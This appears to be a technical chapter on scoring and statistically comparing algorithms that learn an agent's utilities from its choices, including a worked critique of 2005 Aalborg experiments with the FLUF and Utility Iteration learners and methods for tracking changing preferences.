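Accuracy is the share of decisions in which the agent chooses the option with the highest predicted probability. It is proper but not strictly proper, in Gneiting and Raftery's terms, because predicting the true choice probabilities gives the best expected accuracy, but so does any prediction that gives the same option the highest probability.

When the agent always takes the best option, a tester can calculate accuracy over the possible situations without sampling. Weighted accuracy is the total probability of the situations in which the prediction is correct. Unweighted accuracy is the share of possible situations in which it is correct, however rare they are. In the earlier example with rain on 5% of days, always predicting that the friend leaves her umbrella at home gives a weighted accuracy of 90.5%. The unweighted accuracy is 50%, because the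 prediction is wrong when the forecast is rain, one of the two possible forecasts.

Weighted accuracy estimates how often a learner will be right in use. Unweighted accuracy better shows whether it has learned what the agent does in rare situations, though it can give a learner a low score for errors that will rarely matter.

Neither version measures how serious an error is. If an assistant is going to act for the agent, the tester can measure the expected utility lost by acting on the learner's predictions. For each situation, this is the expected utility of the agent's best option minus that of the option the learner ranks highest, both calculated with the agent's true utilities. Suppose a learner wrongly predicts that the friend would leave her umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 0.26. Taking it is worth 0.748 to her and leaving it 0.740, so acting on the prediction would lose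 0.008. The same mistake at a 0.9 chance of rain would lose 0.52, or 65 times as much, though accuracy counts each as one error.

Lost expected utility measures the quality of advice rather than of prediction. All three learners in the table lose nothing because they favor (1, 0), which is the agent's better option. The agent loses an average of 0.269 per decision because it takes the worse option 26.9% of the time and gives up one unit of utility each time. These figures depend on the scale of the utilities, so it helps to divide them by the expected loss from choosing at random, which is 0.5 for this pair.

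### What counts as a good score

A log loss of 0.671 means little on its own. It needs a score to beat and a score that nobody can beat.

The usual score to beat is that of a coin flip, or of equal probabilities when there are more options. With two options this gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and with three it gives ln 3, or 1.099. The limit at the other end is the best attainable score, which is the expected log loss of a predictor that knows the agent's true choice probabilities:

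best attainable log loss = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

This quantity is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For the same agent, it is 0.582 for (1, 0) against (0, 1), but only 0.090 for (4, 0) against (0, 4). For (1, 0) against (0, 2) it is 0.693, and no predictor can do better on average than a coin flip. A loss of 0.582 is therefore as good as can be expected for the first pair but poor for the second. For a set of held-out decisions, the best attainable score is the average of their entropies.

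A learner's score can then be written as the share of the gap it closes:

share = (coin-flip loss − learner's loss) / (coin-flip loss − best attainable loss).

For the learner that predicted 0.525, this is (0.693 − 0.671) / (0.693 − 0.582), or about 20%. The learner that predicted 0.731 closes the whole gap. The learner that predicted 0.993 scores about −590%, far worse than a coin flip, although its accuracy and weights were as good as the others'.

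Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call this share a model's completeness. They point out that the level of accuracy isn't enough on its own, since 55% would be excellent for predicting whether a stock will rise but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. Weather forecasters use a similar formula, the skill score, but Gneiting and Raftery note that the top score usually corresponds to a forecast that is certain of what actually happens. By that standard, a predictor with perfect knowledge of our agent would score only 16%, because some of the agent's choices are unpredictable slips.

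The share is exact when the agent is known, but with people the best attainable score has to be estimated. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table that predicts the outcome in each distinct situation from the outcomes of that same situation in the training data. On this measure, cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 sounds large. The best model they used for how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

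The table needs many observations of each situation. Suppose a tester has seen our agent choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) only ten times, and adds one imaginary choice of each option so that no probability is zero. The table's expected loss is then about 0.62 instead of 0.582, and a flawless learner measured against it would seem to close about 150% of the gap.

Even an exact share depends on which decisions the tester poses, as Fudenberg and colleagues stress. The earlier learner with weights (3, 2) closes 100% of the gap on the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If half of the held-out decisions are between (1, 0) and (0, 2) instead, its average loss is 0.698, slightly worse than a coin, and its share is −8%. (The tester should average the losses first and then take the share. Averaging separate shares would mean dividing by zero for the pair where the agent is indifferent.)

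A coin flip is sometimes too easy a baseline to beat. In the umbrella example with rare rain, a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.905 every day to the friend leaving her umbrella at home has a log loss of 0.314. The best attainable loss is 0, because the forecast perfectly predicts her choices. The predictor therefore closes 55% of the gap between a coin flip and perfect prediction without learning anything about her utilities. Weather forecasters usually avoid this problem by measuring skill against long-run frequencies, and a tester can do the same.

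Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score. This can happen when the two reference scores depend on the observed outcomes. If the tester calculates both from known probabilities, they are fixed numbers, so the share ranks learners exactly as the log loss does.

A high share is also more impressive if the learner couldn't have fitted almost any pattern of choices. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure called restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a model can approximate synthetic datasets. A tester could fit the learner to agents whose choice probabilities are random numbers, not derived from a utility function. If the learner closed most of the gap for these agents too, its success with the known agent would owe little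 to its assumptions about utility.

### Calibration and predictions of zero

A learner is calibrated if the agent makes choices as often as the learner predicts. To check this, testers usually group similar predictions, such as those between 0.7 and 0.8, and compare their average with how often the agent made the predicted choice. The learner that predicts 0.525 is underconfident, since the agent takes the first option 73.1% of the time, and the one that predicts 0.993 is overconfident. In this example, a better value of β would correct both errors. The tester can re-estimate β on separate decisions and score the predictions again. If the excess loss disappears, the learner was right about the relative sizes of the utility differences for those decisions and wrong only about how consistently the agent acts on them.

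Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the example where the preferences switch halfway, the agent takes (1, 0) in about half of its 100 decisions, so a learner that always predicts 0.5 is calibrated over the whole run even though its probability is wrong at every decision. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as making predictions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. With a known agent, the tester can plot each predicted probability against the true one instead of relying on groups of decisions, in which opposite errors can cancel.

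Predictions of zero probability need a separate rule, because the average log loss becomes infinite if the agent even once makes a choice that the learner gave zero probability. An infinite average can't distinguish a learner that made this mistake once from one that made it every day, even if one could argue that the mistake deserves an infinite penalty.

A common repair is to mix the prediction with equal probabilities:

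q′(a) = (1 − ε) · q(a) + ε/n, where n is the number of options.

The result then depends heavily on ε. A learner that is certain our agent will take (1, 0) has an expected log loss of 1.43 with ε = 0.01 and 2.04 with ε = 0.001. The tester should therefore fix ε before seeing any results and use it for every learner. Leaving out the decisions with infinite losses would be much worse, because a learner's certain predictions would then count only when they were right. It is also sensible to report how often each learner assigned zero probability to an option the agent chose, along with the Brier score, which stays finite without ε.

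### Comparing learners over independent agents

Even a perfect predictor's score varies by chance. For the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), its log loss is 0.313 when the agent takes the better option and 1.313 when it takes the worse one. Over 100 such decisions, the average loss has a standard error of 0.044, which is 40% of the gap between a coin flip and the best attainable score. A tester who knows the agent's probabilities can remove this variation by using them to calculate the expected loss, as in the table of three learners, instead of scoring sampled choices.

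Some agents are harder to predict than others, and a learner that misjudges an agent's utilities will make related errors in predicting many of that agent's decisions. Suppose a tester runs 20 agents and scores 100 decisions for each, and the agents' expected losses have a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating the results as 2,000 independent scores gives a standard error of about 0.010, but the correct figure, which accounts for the differences between agents, is about 0.024.

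*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for this correction, for tests of language models in which several questions share a passage of text. Here the agent takes the place of the passage:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of decisions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different decisions by the same agent. If an agent's scores are unrelated, the extra term is about zero. If they are all identical, each agent counts as a single observation.

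When every agent makes the same number of decisions, testers can get nearly the same standard error more easily by averaging each agent's scores and calculating the standard error from those averages. Testers who prefer the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, should resample whole agents, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does with whole groups of related items. In the example, doubling the number of agents would lower the standard error from 0.024 to 0.017, while collecting ten times as many decisions per agent would lower it only to 0.023.

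An agent counts as new only if the tester draws new utilities for it. Rerunning one agent with different random numbers shows how much the result depends on the agent's random mistakes, but not how well the learner would do with other utilities. Likewise, if all the agents face the same influence diagram, the standard error doesn't measure how much the result would vary across decision problems.

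To compare two learners, the tester should give both the same agents and the same decisions and look at the differences. Here are made-up log losses for five agents:

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.580 |
| Learner B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.604 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.024 |

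The difference of 0.024 has a standard error of 0.005 because both rows come from the same agents. Agents that are hard for one learner are hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. If the rows came from different agents, the standard error would be 0.077, and the difference would be too small to tell from chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that pairing reduces the standard error whenever the scores are positively correlated. It also covers comparisons of more than two models, where a single overall test can check for any difference among them. That test is a sensible first step with five learners, because they form ten pairs and one of these may well look different by chance.

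Five agents are too few for the usual rule of two standard errors. A t distribution, which allows for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 0.010 to 0.038 for the difference. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on the normal approximation, including those corrected for grouping, are unreliable in small samples, and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better. It is usually easier to simulate more agents. If the differences between two learners have a standard deviation of 0.03 across agents, a tester needs about 70 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01.

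The spread of losses across the parts of a cross-validation can't replace these calculations. Hess and van Cranenburgh decline to use it as a standard error because their training sets contain mostly the same people. The spread can also exaggerate the uncertainty about which model is better, since a part with unusually unpredictable people raises every model's loss.

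## A complete test worked through: the Aalborg experiments of 2005

Hansen and colleagues developed the learners FLUF and Utility Iteration at Aalborg and tested them on agents whose utilities stayed the same, drifted or changed suddenly. They described the work in an unreviewed student report. Their supervisor was Thomas Nielsen, who with Jensen had published two algorithms for inconsistent decision makers the year before. The experiments are old and small, but they show every step of a test and some mistakes that are easy to repeat.

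### The agent and its problem

The simulated agent makes two decisions, A and then T. The influence diagram names its nodes only by letters, but they can be read as a farmer's observations and choices. The farmer gets one reading of the crop's quality and another of how diseased it is, each with four possible values, and picks one of four treatments (A). Later, the farmer gets a third reading, with seven possible values, that gives an idea of the coming harvest, and picks one of three times to bring it in (T). Four of the utilities depend on the treatment and could represent its cost. The other 21 depend on the state of the harvest and the time chosen.

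The learner therefore has 25 utilities to estimate. Decision A can come up in 16 situations and T in 448, because the earlier readings and the treatment count as part of the situation at T. One observation is a single pass through the problem, with both decisions and the readings before them. A run has 200 observations, so most of the situations at T never occur in it.

Hansen and colleagues chose lower utilities for the treatments than for the harvest. Otherwise one treatment could have been best regardless of the readings, and predicting A would have tested very little. The agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and the learner knows every probability in the diagram.

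The researchers ran each experiment ten times and limited the learners to the latest 100 observations. They scored each learner by comparing its predictions with the agent's best choices in every situation that could arise, so they didn't need to hold out any observations. For each decision, they calculated weighted and unweighted accuracy; the accuracies below are weighted. They also calculated the expected utility the agent would get by following the learner's predictions, given here as a share of the maximum possible. Accuracy matters more than expected utility if the agent is an opponent whose next move the learner has to anticipate.

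Hansen and colleagues take the unusual view that all changes in an agent's behaviour come from something the model leaves out. A bus driver who stays up on Monday night to watch football may drive differently on Tuesday, and in a model that doesn't include his sleep, this will appear as a change in his preferences. In the experiments, though, they simulated preference changes by changing the utilities directly. They also tested noise, but not changes to the problem.

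### What each learner does when observations conflict

All three learners turn choices into constraints on the utilities. FLUF loosens the constraints that depend on unobserved decisions, while Utility Iteration and Imputing by Comparison fill in those decisions with guesses.

Utility Iteration bases its guesses on its current estimate of the utilities. Imputing by Comparison picks the option whose outcome probabilities are closest to those of a choice the agent was observed to make. In the earlier example with the green and red signals, the agent chose Y after green, which gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. After red, X would give 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and Y would give 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The squared differences from the observed choice add up to 0.18 for X and 0.14 for Y, so Imputing by Comparison fills in Y, whereas Utility Iteration filled in X.

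Observations conflict when the only utilities that satisfy all their constraints are trivial ones that make the agent indifferent between its options. The learner then has to drop some of those constraints, and which ones it should drop depends on whether the agent's preferences have changed or the new observation is noise.

FLUF has two rules for handling changing preferences. "Always Guilty" deletes constraints, starting with the oldest, until the conflict disappears. "Innocent Until Proven Guilty" deletes only constraints involved in the conflict, again starting with the oldest. In an earlier project by the same students, the two rules did about equally well under drift, but Always Guilty recovered faster from a sudden change, so the students used only that rule in 2005.

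The other two learners follow a version of Always Guilty that deletes whole observations, because if one choice in an observation is out of date, the agent probably made the other one with the old utilities too. These learners can't use the Innocent rule. All their constraints meet at the trivial utilities, so once only those utilities are left, every constraint looks involved in the conflict.

To handle noise, the learner deletes at most one observation per conflict. During the first few conflicts, it removes each observation in turn, starting with the oldest, and puts it back if the conflict remains. This order gives it a chance to find an early error. After a set number of conflicts, it tries removing the newest observation first.

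Another rule loosens constraints as they age, so that conflicts rarely arise. Take the constraint −0.3v1 + 0.2v2 + 0.1v3 > 0 from the earlier example. Each new observation could shrink the negative coefficient by a tenth of its original value, so that it would be −0.15 after five observations. After ten it would be zero, and the constraint would no longer rule anything out. Adding a growing constant to the left side instead wouldn't work, because multiplying all the utilities by the same small number leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so even a tiny constant would allow every possible pattern of choices.

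Suppose a learner has 50 observations, and the 51st conflicts only with the 40th:

| Rule | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| Always Guilty | Observations 1 to 40 |
| Innocent Until Proven Guilty | Observation 40 |
| Noise rule, first few conflicts | Observation 40 |
| Noise rule, later conflicts | Observation 51 |
| Loosening over ten observations | Nothing new, since observation 40 has already expired |

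Hansen and colleagues point out that, beyond the three learners, FLUF's rules would also work with the 2001 method of Chajewska and colleagues, which builds the same constraints but cannot handle a changing agent.

Hansen and colleagues chose which rule Utility Iteration and Imputing by Comparison used. They supplied the noise rule when the agent's record was noisy and a rule for changing preferences when its utilities changed, and they never mixed the two. The learner therefore didn't have to tell a change in preferences from a mistake, which is one of the hardest parts of following an agent.

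They did suggest two ways for a learner to decide, but tested neither. If the learner knows how often noise occurs, it could attribute conflicts to the new observations until conflicts become more frequent than noise, and then start attributing them to the old ones. Or it could calculate how much expected utility the agent would lose by the new choice under the previous estimate, and treat the choice as noise if the loss is very large. They note that the second method fails after a sudden change, because the first choices under the new utilities appear to involve equally large losses.

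### An agent that never changes

The first experiment kept the utilities fixed, to show how well the learners do when there is nothing to follow.

| | FLUF | Utility Iteration | Imputing by Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attainable expected utility at the start | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Highest share, and observations needed | 0.98 after 22 | 0.99 after 34 | 0.99 after 32 |
| Accuracy on A once it levels off | About 0.8 | 0.97 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 |
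| Observations needed for 0.98 accuracy on T | 50 | 53 | 39 |

FLUF mispredicts about one treatment in five, while the other two learners mispredict almost none. This is probably because T comes last, so FLUF never has to loosen the constraints it gets from T, whereas its constraints from A depend on what the agent would do later.

The share of expected utility hardly shows this failure. It also makes every learner look good from the start, since all three begin at 0.86 or 0.87, so a result of 0.98 is best read as closing most of a fairly small gap. Hansen and colleagues don't report the score of an agent choosing at random, which would have made the scale easier to interpret.

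The two methods that guess did almost equally well in this experiment and in most of the others, even though they can guess differently from the same observation. Having a complete plan apparently mattered more in this problem than how the learner filled it in.

### One sudden change

In the next experiment, the utilities jumped to new values after 100 observations. Hansen and colleagues designed the jump so that the agent's choice would change in at least a third of the possible situations.

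All three learners had predicted T with an accuracy of about 0.95 or better before the jump. Accuracy then fell to about 0.2, worse than picking one of the three options at random, because the learners were still predicting the old choices. Within about 30 more observations, accuracy on T returned to around 0.98. FLUF's share of the attainable expected utility also took 30 observations to return to 0.98, and the other two learners recovered faster.

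All three learners seem to have discarded nearly everything they had learned about the old preferences and started again, since they reportedly kept around 50 observations on average. Over a run of 200, a learner that starts again from nothing at the halfway point keeps an average of about 50, while one that is limited to the latest 100 but deletes nothing else keeps 75. Starting again suits a complete change in preferences, but it would discard useful observations if only a few utilities had changed.

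The results for decision A look even better, but the change in utilities had also made A much easier to predict. Accuracy fell to around 0.65 and then rose to 0.99 within about 30 observations, even for FLUF, which had never got much above 0.8 before the change. Hansen and colleagues noticed that, under the new utilities, the same option at A was best in every situation. A rule that repeated the agent's latest choice at A would therefore have been right every time from the second observation after the change, without estimating any utilities.

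So the recovery at A partly reflects an easier problem, and T is better evidence that the learners can follow a change. A tester can catch this by repeating the initial checks on the new utilities, especially the check for whether one option is now always best. The tester can also train a fresh learner on the new utilities alone to see whether the old preferences slowed the recovery. They did if the fresh learner needs only five observations, but not if it also needs 30.

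Loosening constraints with age sped up the recovery. The learners' share of expected utility dropped to about 0.83 at the change, then rose to 0.91 by observation 102 and 0.96 by observation 105. Before the change, their share had generally been about 0.02 lower than with deletion, because the learners were also discarding observations that were still valid. The easier decision at A probably explains some of this speed too.

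### Repeated changes

In another version, the utilities jumped repeatedly, first after only 10 observations. FLUF's share of the expected utility fell from about 0.88 at the start to 0.64 at the first jump, then climbed to 0.96 before the next one, and this pattern continued throughout the run. In general, the learners that guess recovered faster. Their accuracy on T peaked at about 0.97 between jumps and fell to about 0.7 after each one. On A, it ranged from 0.2 to 1.

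Hansen and colleagues also tried loosening with FLUF here. Its worst share fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its average between jumps rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Which rule is better depends on whether a user cares more about the average or the worst moments.

### Drift

The experiments used three kinds of drift, each with steps of at most 0.01 per observation on a scale from 0 to 1. In one-way drift, each utility moved in the same direction by the same amount every time. In the second kind, which the project calls local drift, the steps were random but each utility stayed within 20% of its original value. In the third, the steps were random without that limit. The program rescaled the utilities after every step.

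| Accuracy | One-way | Within 20% | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, FLUF | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A, the other two | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| T, all three | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

These are approximate averages. The write-up gives inconsistent accuracies for drift within 20%. It reports about 0.7 for A and for T and repeats that figure later, but its discussion of loosening gives about 0.9 for all three learners on both decisions, much the same as without loosening. The 0.7 is more likely to be right. The 0.9 may come from confusing accuracy with the share of expected utility, which was between 0.86 and 0.96 in this experiment.

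Accuracy was far below the 0.98 that the learners reached on T when nothing changed, but the agent would have lost little by following their predictions. Under one-way drift, the learners mispredicted T about 40% of the time, yet following them would still have achieved 92% to 96% of the attainable expected utility. One plausible reason is that drift often changes choices between nearly tied options, where a wrong prediction loses almost no utility.

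Hansen and colleagues used the same maximum step for all three kinds of preference change to make them easier to compare. But the same maximum step can produce very different total changes. A utility that moves by 0.005 in the same direction every time covers the whole scale in 200 observations, before any rescaling. If it instead takes random steps spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, it typically ends up only about 0.08 from where it started. Even so, the learners' share of expected utility was highest under one-way drift, where the utilities moved furthest. A comparison based on how many of the agent's choices changed would have been more informative.

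The deletion rule was probably part of the trouble. Under drift, the learners kept only about 10 observations on average and never more than 35. If drift reverses an agent's preference between two nearly equal options, that is enough to create a conflict, and Always Guilty then deletes everything up to the observation that caused it. This seems especially wasteful for drift within 20%, because the utilities never move far and most old observations stay roughly right. At that level of drift, the learners' share of expected utility stopped improving after about 20 observations.

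Loosening didn't help much with this kind of drift. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the newest constraint dominates under either rule, because deletion leaves few older constraints and loosening weakens them. A learner that allowed for occasional mistakes when the agent chose between nearly equal options could have kept more of its data.

It is also hard to tell how much better the guessing methods were under drift. The write-up gives "variances" of up to 0.4 for the accuracies, but a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so these are probably standard deviations. In that case, under one-way drift, FLUF's accuracy on A was about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and Utility Iteration's was about 0.8, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. With ten runs each, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.13 at any one point in the run, so it could easily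 be due to chance. If the learners saw the same observations, comparing them run by run might have settled whether the difference was real.

### Noise

In the noise experiment, each observation had a 5% chance of being corrupted, which meant about 10 corrupted observations per run. To corrupt an observation, the program picked three nodes at random and put each in a random state. Sometimes a node was already in that state, so the real error rate was a little lower.

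With the noise rule, Utility Iteration and Imputing by Comparison reached 0.99 of the attainable expected utility after about 40 observations and stayed close to it. Their accuracy reached 0.99 on A after about 30 observations and 0.98 on T after 65. These results were almost as good as those with clean records but took about 20 more observations. Hansen and colleagues also ran Utility Iteration with its rule for an unchanging agent, which deletes the observation it is processing when a conflict appears. With that rule, its share of the attainable expected utility varied between 0.97 and 0.99, and its accuracy on T varied between 0.9 and 0.99.

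The noise rule therefore helped, but the noise did little harm even without it. FLUF, which had no noise rule, kept only about 35 observations on average, while the others kept about 75. It presumably deleted good observations to make room for bad ones. Hansen and colleagues caution that they tried only one problem and one rate of noise, and that more frequent noise might expose weaknesses in the rule.

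### Why earlier decisions are harder to predict

Hansen and colleagues were curious about FLUF's trouble with A, so they added a third decision, D, which the agent makes before A and T. D has three options and can come up in 12 situations. They ran FLUF and Utility Iteration on this version, with the agent's preferences changing suddenly halfway through.

Utility Iteration predicted D with an accuracy of 0.95 both before and after the change. FLUF's accuracy varied between 0.4 and 0.8 without improving, fell to 0.2 at the change, and took about 50 observations to recover. Yet before the change, FLUF reached about 0.97 of the attainable expected utility, compared with 0.99 for Utility Iteration. An adviser using FLUF would have done nearly as well as one using Utility Iteration, but an opponent using FLUF to predict D would often have been wrong. A tester who reported only expected utility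 would have missed this difference in accuracy.

The version with a third decision gives another reason to distrust the easy recovery at A. In the original problem, FLUF's accuracy on A rose from 0.8 before the change to 0.99 after it, but with the third decision added, it fell from just below 0.9 to between 0.7 and 0.8. Hansen and colleagues concluded that FLUF's accuracy probably depended more on the particular utilities they had picked than on whether the agent had changed.

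They attribute the differences between the decisions to how far each one is from the outcomes. When the farmer picks a harvest time, the last reading leaves little uncertainty about the harvest. The learner can usually predict the choice if it has the utilities in the right order. An earlier decision leads to several possible outcomes, which the agent has to weigh against one another, so the learner also needs the relative sizes of the utilities.

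Suppose the farmer's utility is 0 for a poor harvest, 0.6 for a fair one and 1 for a good one, but the learner estimates only 0.3 for the fair one. The learner still ranks the harvests in the right order, so it correctly predicts that the farmer will choose a certain fair harvest over a certain poor one. Now suppose one treatment guarantees a fair harvest, while another gives a good or a poor one with equal chances. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the farmer takes the safe treatment, but the learner's estimate of 0.3 leads it to predict the gamble.

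At A, the learner must also know how the cost of a treatment compares with the value of a better harvest. At D, both kinds of utility are still uncertain, so rough estimates are even less likely to be good enough. Utility Iteration's accuracy of 0.95 on D shows that a learner can get these decisions right if its estimates are good. When the utilities drifted within 20%, its accuracy on D ranged from 0.35, barely better than guessing, to 0.85.

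The results on a much larger problem, with four decisions and 121 utilities, fit this explanation only loosely. Under the same kind of drift, Utility Iteration predicted the last decision and one earlier decision with an accuracy of about 0.7, and the other two with about 0.5. The decisions also differed in their number of options, so distance from the outcomes wasn't the only thing that varied. FLUF was left out because it hadn't processed even one observation after 30 minutes.

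A tester would do better to report accuracy separately for each decision, because a high average can come mostly from late decisions, which a learner can predict with only a rough estimate of the agent's preferences.

### What a repeat of the test should change

The project scores each prediction only as correct or incorrect. None of the three learners produces probabilities, so a repeat of the test would have to add a choice rule to use the log loss. It would also need some agents that choose noisily, because the agent in these experiments always takes the best option, as the learners assume.

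The experiments also used too few problems and too few agents. Nearly all the results come from one influence diagram and two variations of it. In the experiments with one sudden change, all ten runs used the same old and new utilities and differed only in the observations, so they amount to a single agent run ten times. Drawing new utilities for every run would have fixed this without adding computing time. Running time did limit the number of runs, since Imputing by Comparison took about ten hours per run with an unchanging agent.

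The project also doesn't compare the learners with a simple predictor. A table of the agent's latest choice in each situation would have been a natural baseline. It might have done quite well at A, where there are 16 situations and up to 100 observations, and the comparison would have shown how much the learners gained from estimating utilities. At T, most situations never come up during a run, so the table would have had little data to use.

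Hansen and colleagues also knew all 25 true utilities, but none of their measures compares the learners' estimates with them. They had reason to make this comparison, because they argue that FLUF, if given the wrong probabilities, can compensate by estimating the wrong utilities and still predict the agent's choices.

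## How learners follow changing preferences, and what recent tests found

The 2005 learners deleted old observations when newer ones contradicted them. A learner that assumes the logit rule can't do this, because the rule gives every option some chance of being chosen, so no choice strictly contradicts another. If it weights all choices equally, it will treat a change in preferences as a series of mistakes and estimate utilities between the old and new ones. To discount old choices, it can instead keep only the recent ones, give choices less weight as they age, start again when it detects a change, or assume from the outset that the utilities change.

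### Windows and fading weights

A window learner fits its utilities to the latest n decisions and ignores the rest. Take again the agent that switches from (2, 1) to (1, 2) at decision 51 and always chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A learner that still has exactly the old weights then has an expected log loss of 1.044, against a best attainable 0.582. Real learners have to estimate. The ones in this table take the frequency of each option in their window, after adding one imaginary choice of each so that they never predict 0 or 1:

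| Choices seen since the change | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, latest 10 choices | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Expected loss, latest 50 choices | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Expected loss, every choice so far | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The learner with the short window recovers within ten decisions, but its error never falls below 0.62 because ten choices are too few to estimate a probability accurately. The learner with the long window takes 50 decisions to recover and then predicts better. Without a window, the learner still predicts no better than chance after 50 new choices.

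When preferences change gradually, a learner with a long window always lags somewhat. The choices in a window of 50 are about 25 decisions old on average, so when the drifting agent reaches the midpoint and becomes indifferent, the learner still gives (1, 0) a probability of about 0.62. This lag adds about 0.03 to the expected loss, and estimating from only 50 choices adds another 0.01. With a window of 10, lag adds only about 0.001, but estimation error adds 0.04. Both windows therefore lose about 0.04 in total, mostly from lag with the longer window and from estimation error with the shorter one. A window of 25 to 30 loses a little under 0.03. Doubling the window roughly halves the loss from estimation error and quadruples the loss from lag. An agent with more weights requires a longer window, because the learner has to estimate more values from the same choices.

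Instead of cutting old choices off at a fixed age, a learner can let them fade. It multiplies each decision's log probability by a factor that shrinks with age and picks the weights w that maximise

Σ γ^(T − 1 − t) · ln P(choice at t | w),

where T is the decision to be predicted and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.96, the choices have about the same average age as in a window of 50, and they determine a stable probability about as precisely. After a sudden change, though, the two methods recover differently. Ten decisions later, old choices make up 80% of the window but only 66% of the faded record. After 50 decisions they have left the window entirely, while in the faded record they still have 13% of the weight.

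*Right Now, Wrong Then* analyses fading weights mathematically and splits the error into a learning part, from having too little data, and a tracking part, from having data that is out of date. For its bound on the resulting loss of reward, it sets

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T)),

where B is the variation budget, d is the number of weights and T is the number of time steps. For the drifting agent, B is 1.41, d is 2 and T is 100, so γ comes to 0.92. This is close to 0.93, the value that corresponds to a window of 27, though the agreement is partly luck because the bound leaves out constants. The formula also gives 0.92 for the single change, where the weights move the same total distance all at once.

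Both methods forget everything at the same rate, which discards useful information if only some preferences have changed. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system for AI assistants that uses three rates. Each day, confidence in a stored preference is multiplied by exp(−0.01) if it is a stable value, exp(−0.1) if it belongs to one project or setting, and exp(−0.5) if it is a passing goal. After a week without confirmation, 93%, 50% and 3% of the confidence remain, before the system applies a learned adjustment. The researchers chose these rates by a grid search on validation data and then kept them fixed. When they let the system learn the rates during training, the three converged towards a single value, and the system followed fewer of the users' real changes.

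### Plotting the loss against time since the change

A single average over the run can't show whether a learner was slow or imprecise. In the 50 decisions after the single change, the learner with a window of 50 accumulates about 8.0 of loss beyond the best attainable, and the learner with a window of 10 about 3.4. Once both have recovered, the longer window's loss is lower by about 0.028 per decision, so it needs about 160 stable decisions to catch up. If the preferences change about once every 210 decisions, both learners average a loss of 0.63, even though the longer window adapts more slowly and the shorter one is less precise once preferences are stable.

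It is more informative to line the runs up at the moment of change:

1. Simulate many agents with different utilities, and make them change at different dates.
2. At every decision, use the agent's true probabilities to calculate the learner's expected loss, and subtract the best attainable loss.
3. Renumber each run so that the change falls at 0, and average over agents.
4. Plot the result from, say, 20 decisions before the change to 60 after it, with a second line for copies of the agents that never change.

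With a window of 50, the line would start at 0.01, jump to 0.46, fall to 0.12 after 25 decisions and return to 0.01 after 50. With a window of 10, it would start at 0.04, jump to 0.44 and return to 0.04 after 10 decisions. The level before the jump shows the effect of imprecision, and the width of the hump shows the lag.

When preferences change gradually, there is no single moment of change at which to align the results, so the horizontal axis has to show the decision number or the share of the change completed. Subtracting the best attainable loss matters even more here, because even a perfect predictor's loss rises from 0.58 to 0.69 as the agent approaches indifference, then falls again. In a plot of the raw loss, this rise and fall would look like a learner losing track of the preferences and recovering.

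### Detecting a change and starting again

A learner that restarts only when it detects a change can use the whole record of choices as long as the preferences stay the same. Suppose it has settled on a probability of 0.731 for (1, 0). Its loss is then 0.313 when the agent takes (1, 0) and 1.313 when the agent takes (0, 1), and its average loss over the latest 20 choices should be about 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The learner could signal a change when that average is more than three standard deviations too high, which happens when the agent has taken (0, 1) at least 12 times in 20. If the agent hasn't changed, any given 20 choices have about a 1 in 500 chance of triggering this signal. After the single change, the learner usually detects it within about a dozen decisions.

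The learner then has to decide how many past choices to discard. If it discards all of them, its next prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693, and the loss falls to 0.62 after ten more choices. If it keeps the latest 20, it starts with some information, but about eight of those choices still come from before the change. Discarding choices after a false alarm raises the loss in the same way, with no benefit because the preferences have not changed.

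This method handles gradual change poorly. Under one-way drift, the same alarm usually wouldn't sound until after the midpoint, when the agent no longer prefers the first option. A lower threshold would catch the drift sooner but would produce more false alarms when the agent merely makes mistakes.

*PEARL* describes a method that forgets selectively when it detects a change in a user's preferences. For each user, the method keeps a running average of the error in its predicted ratings, with 70% of the weight on the latest error. When a new error exceeds that average, the method becomes less certain about the combination of features that produced it, but no less certain about everything else. If someone who liked short, formal answers starts to prefer long ones, the method can relearn the preference for length while keeping what it learned about formality. The trigger is very sensitive and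 fires in about 40% of interactions, so it must often respond to noise. The response is mild, however, because the method only becomes more likely to try options of that kind.

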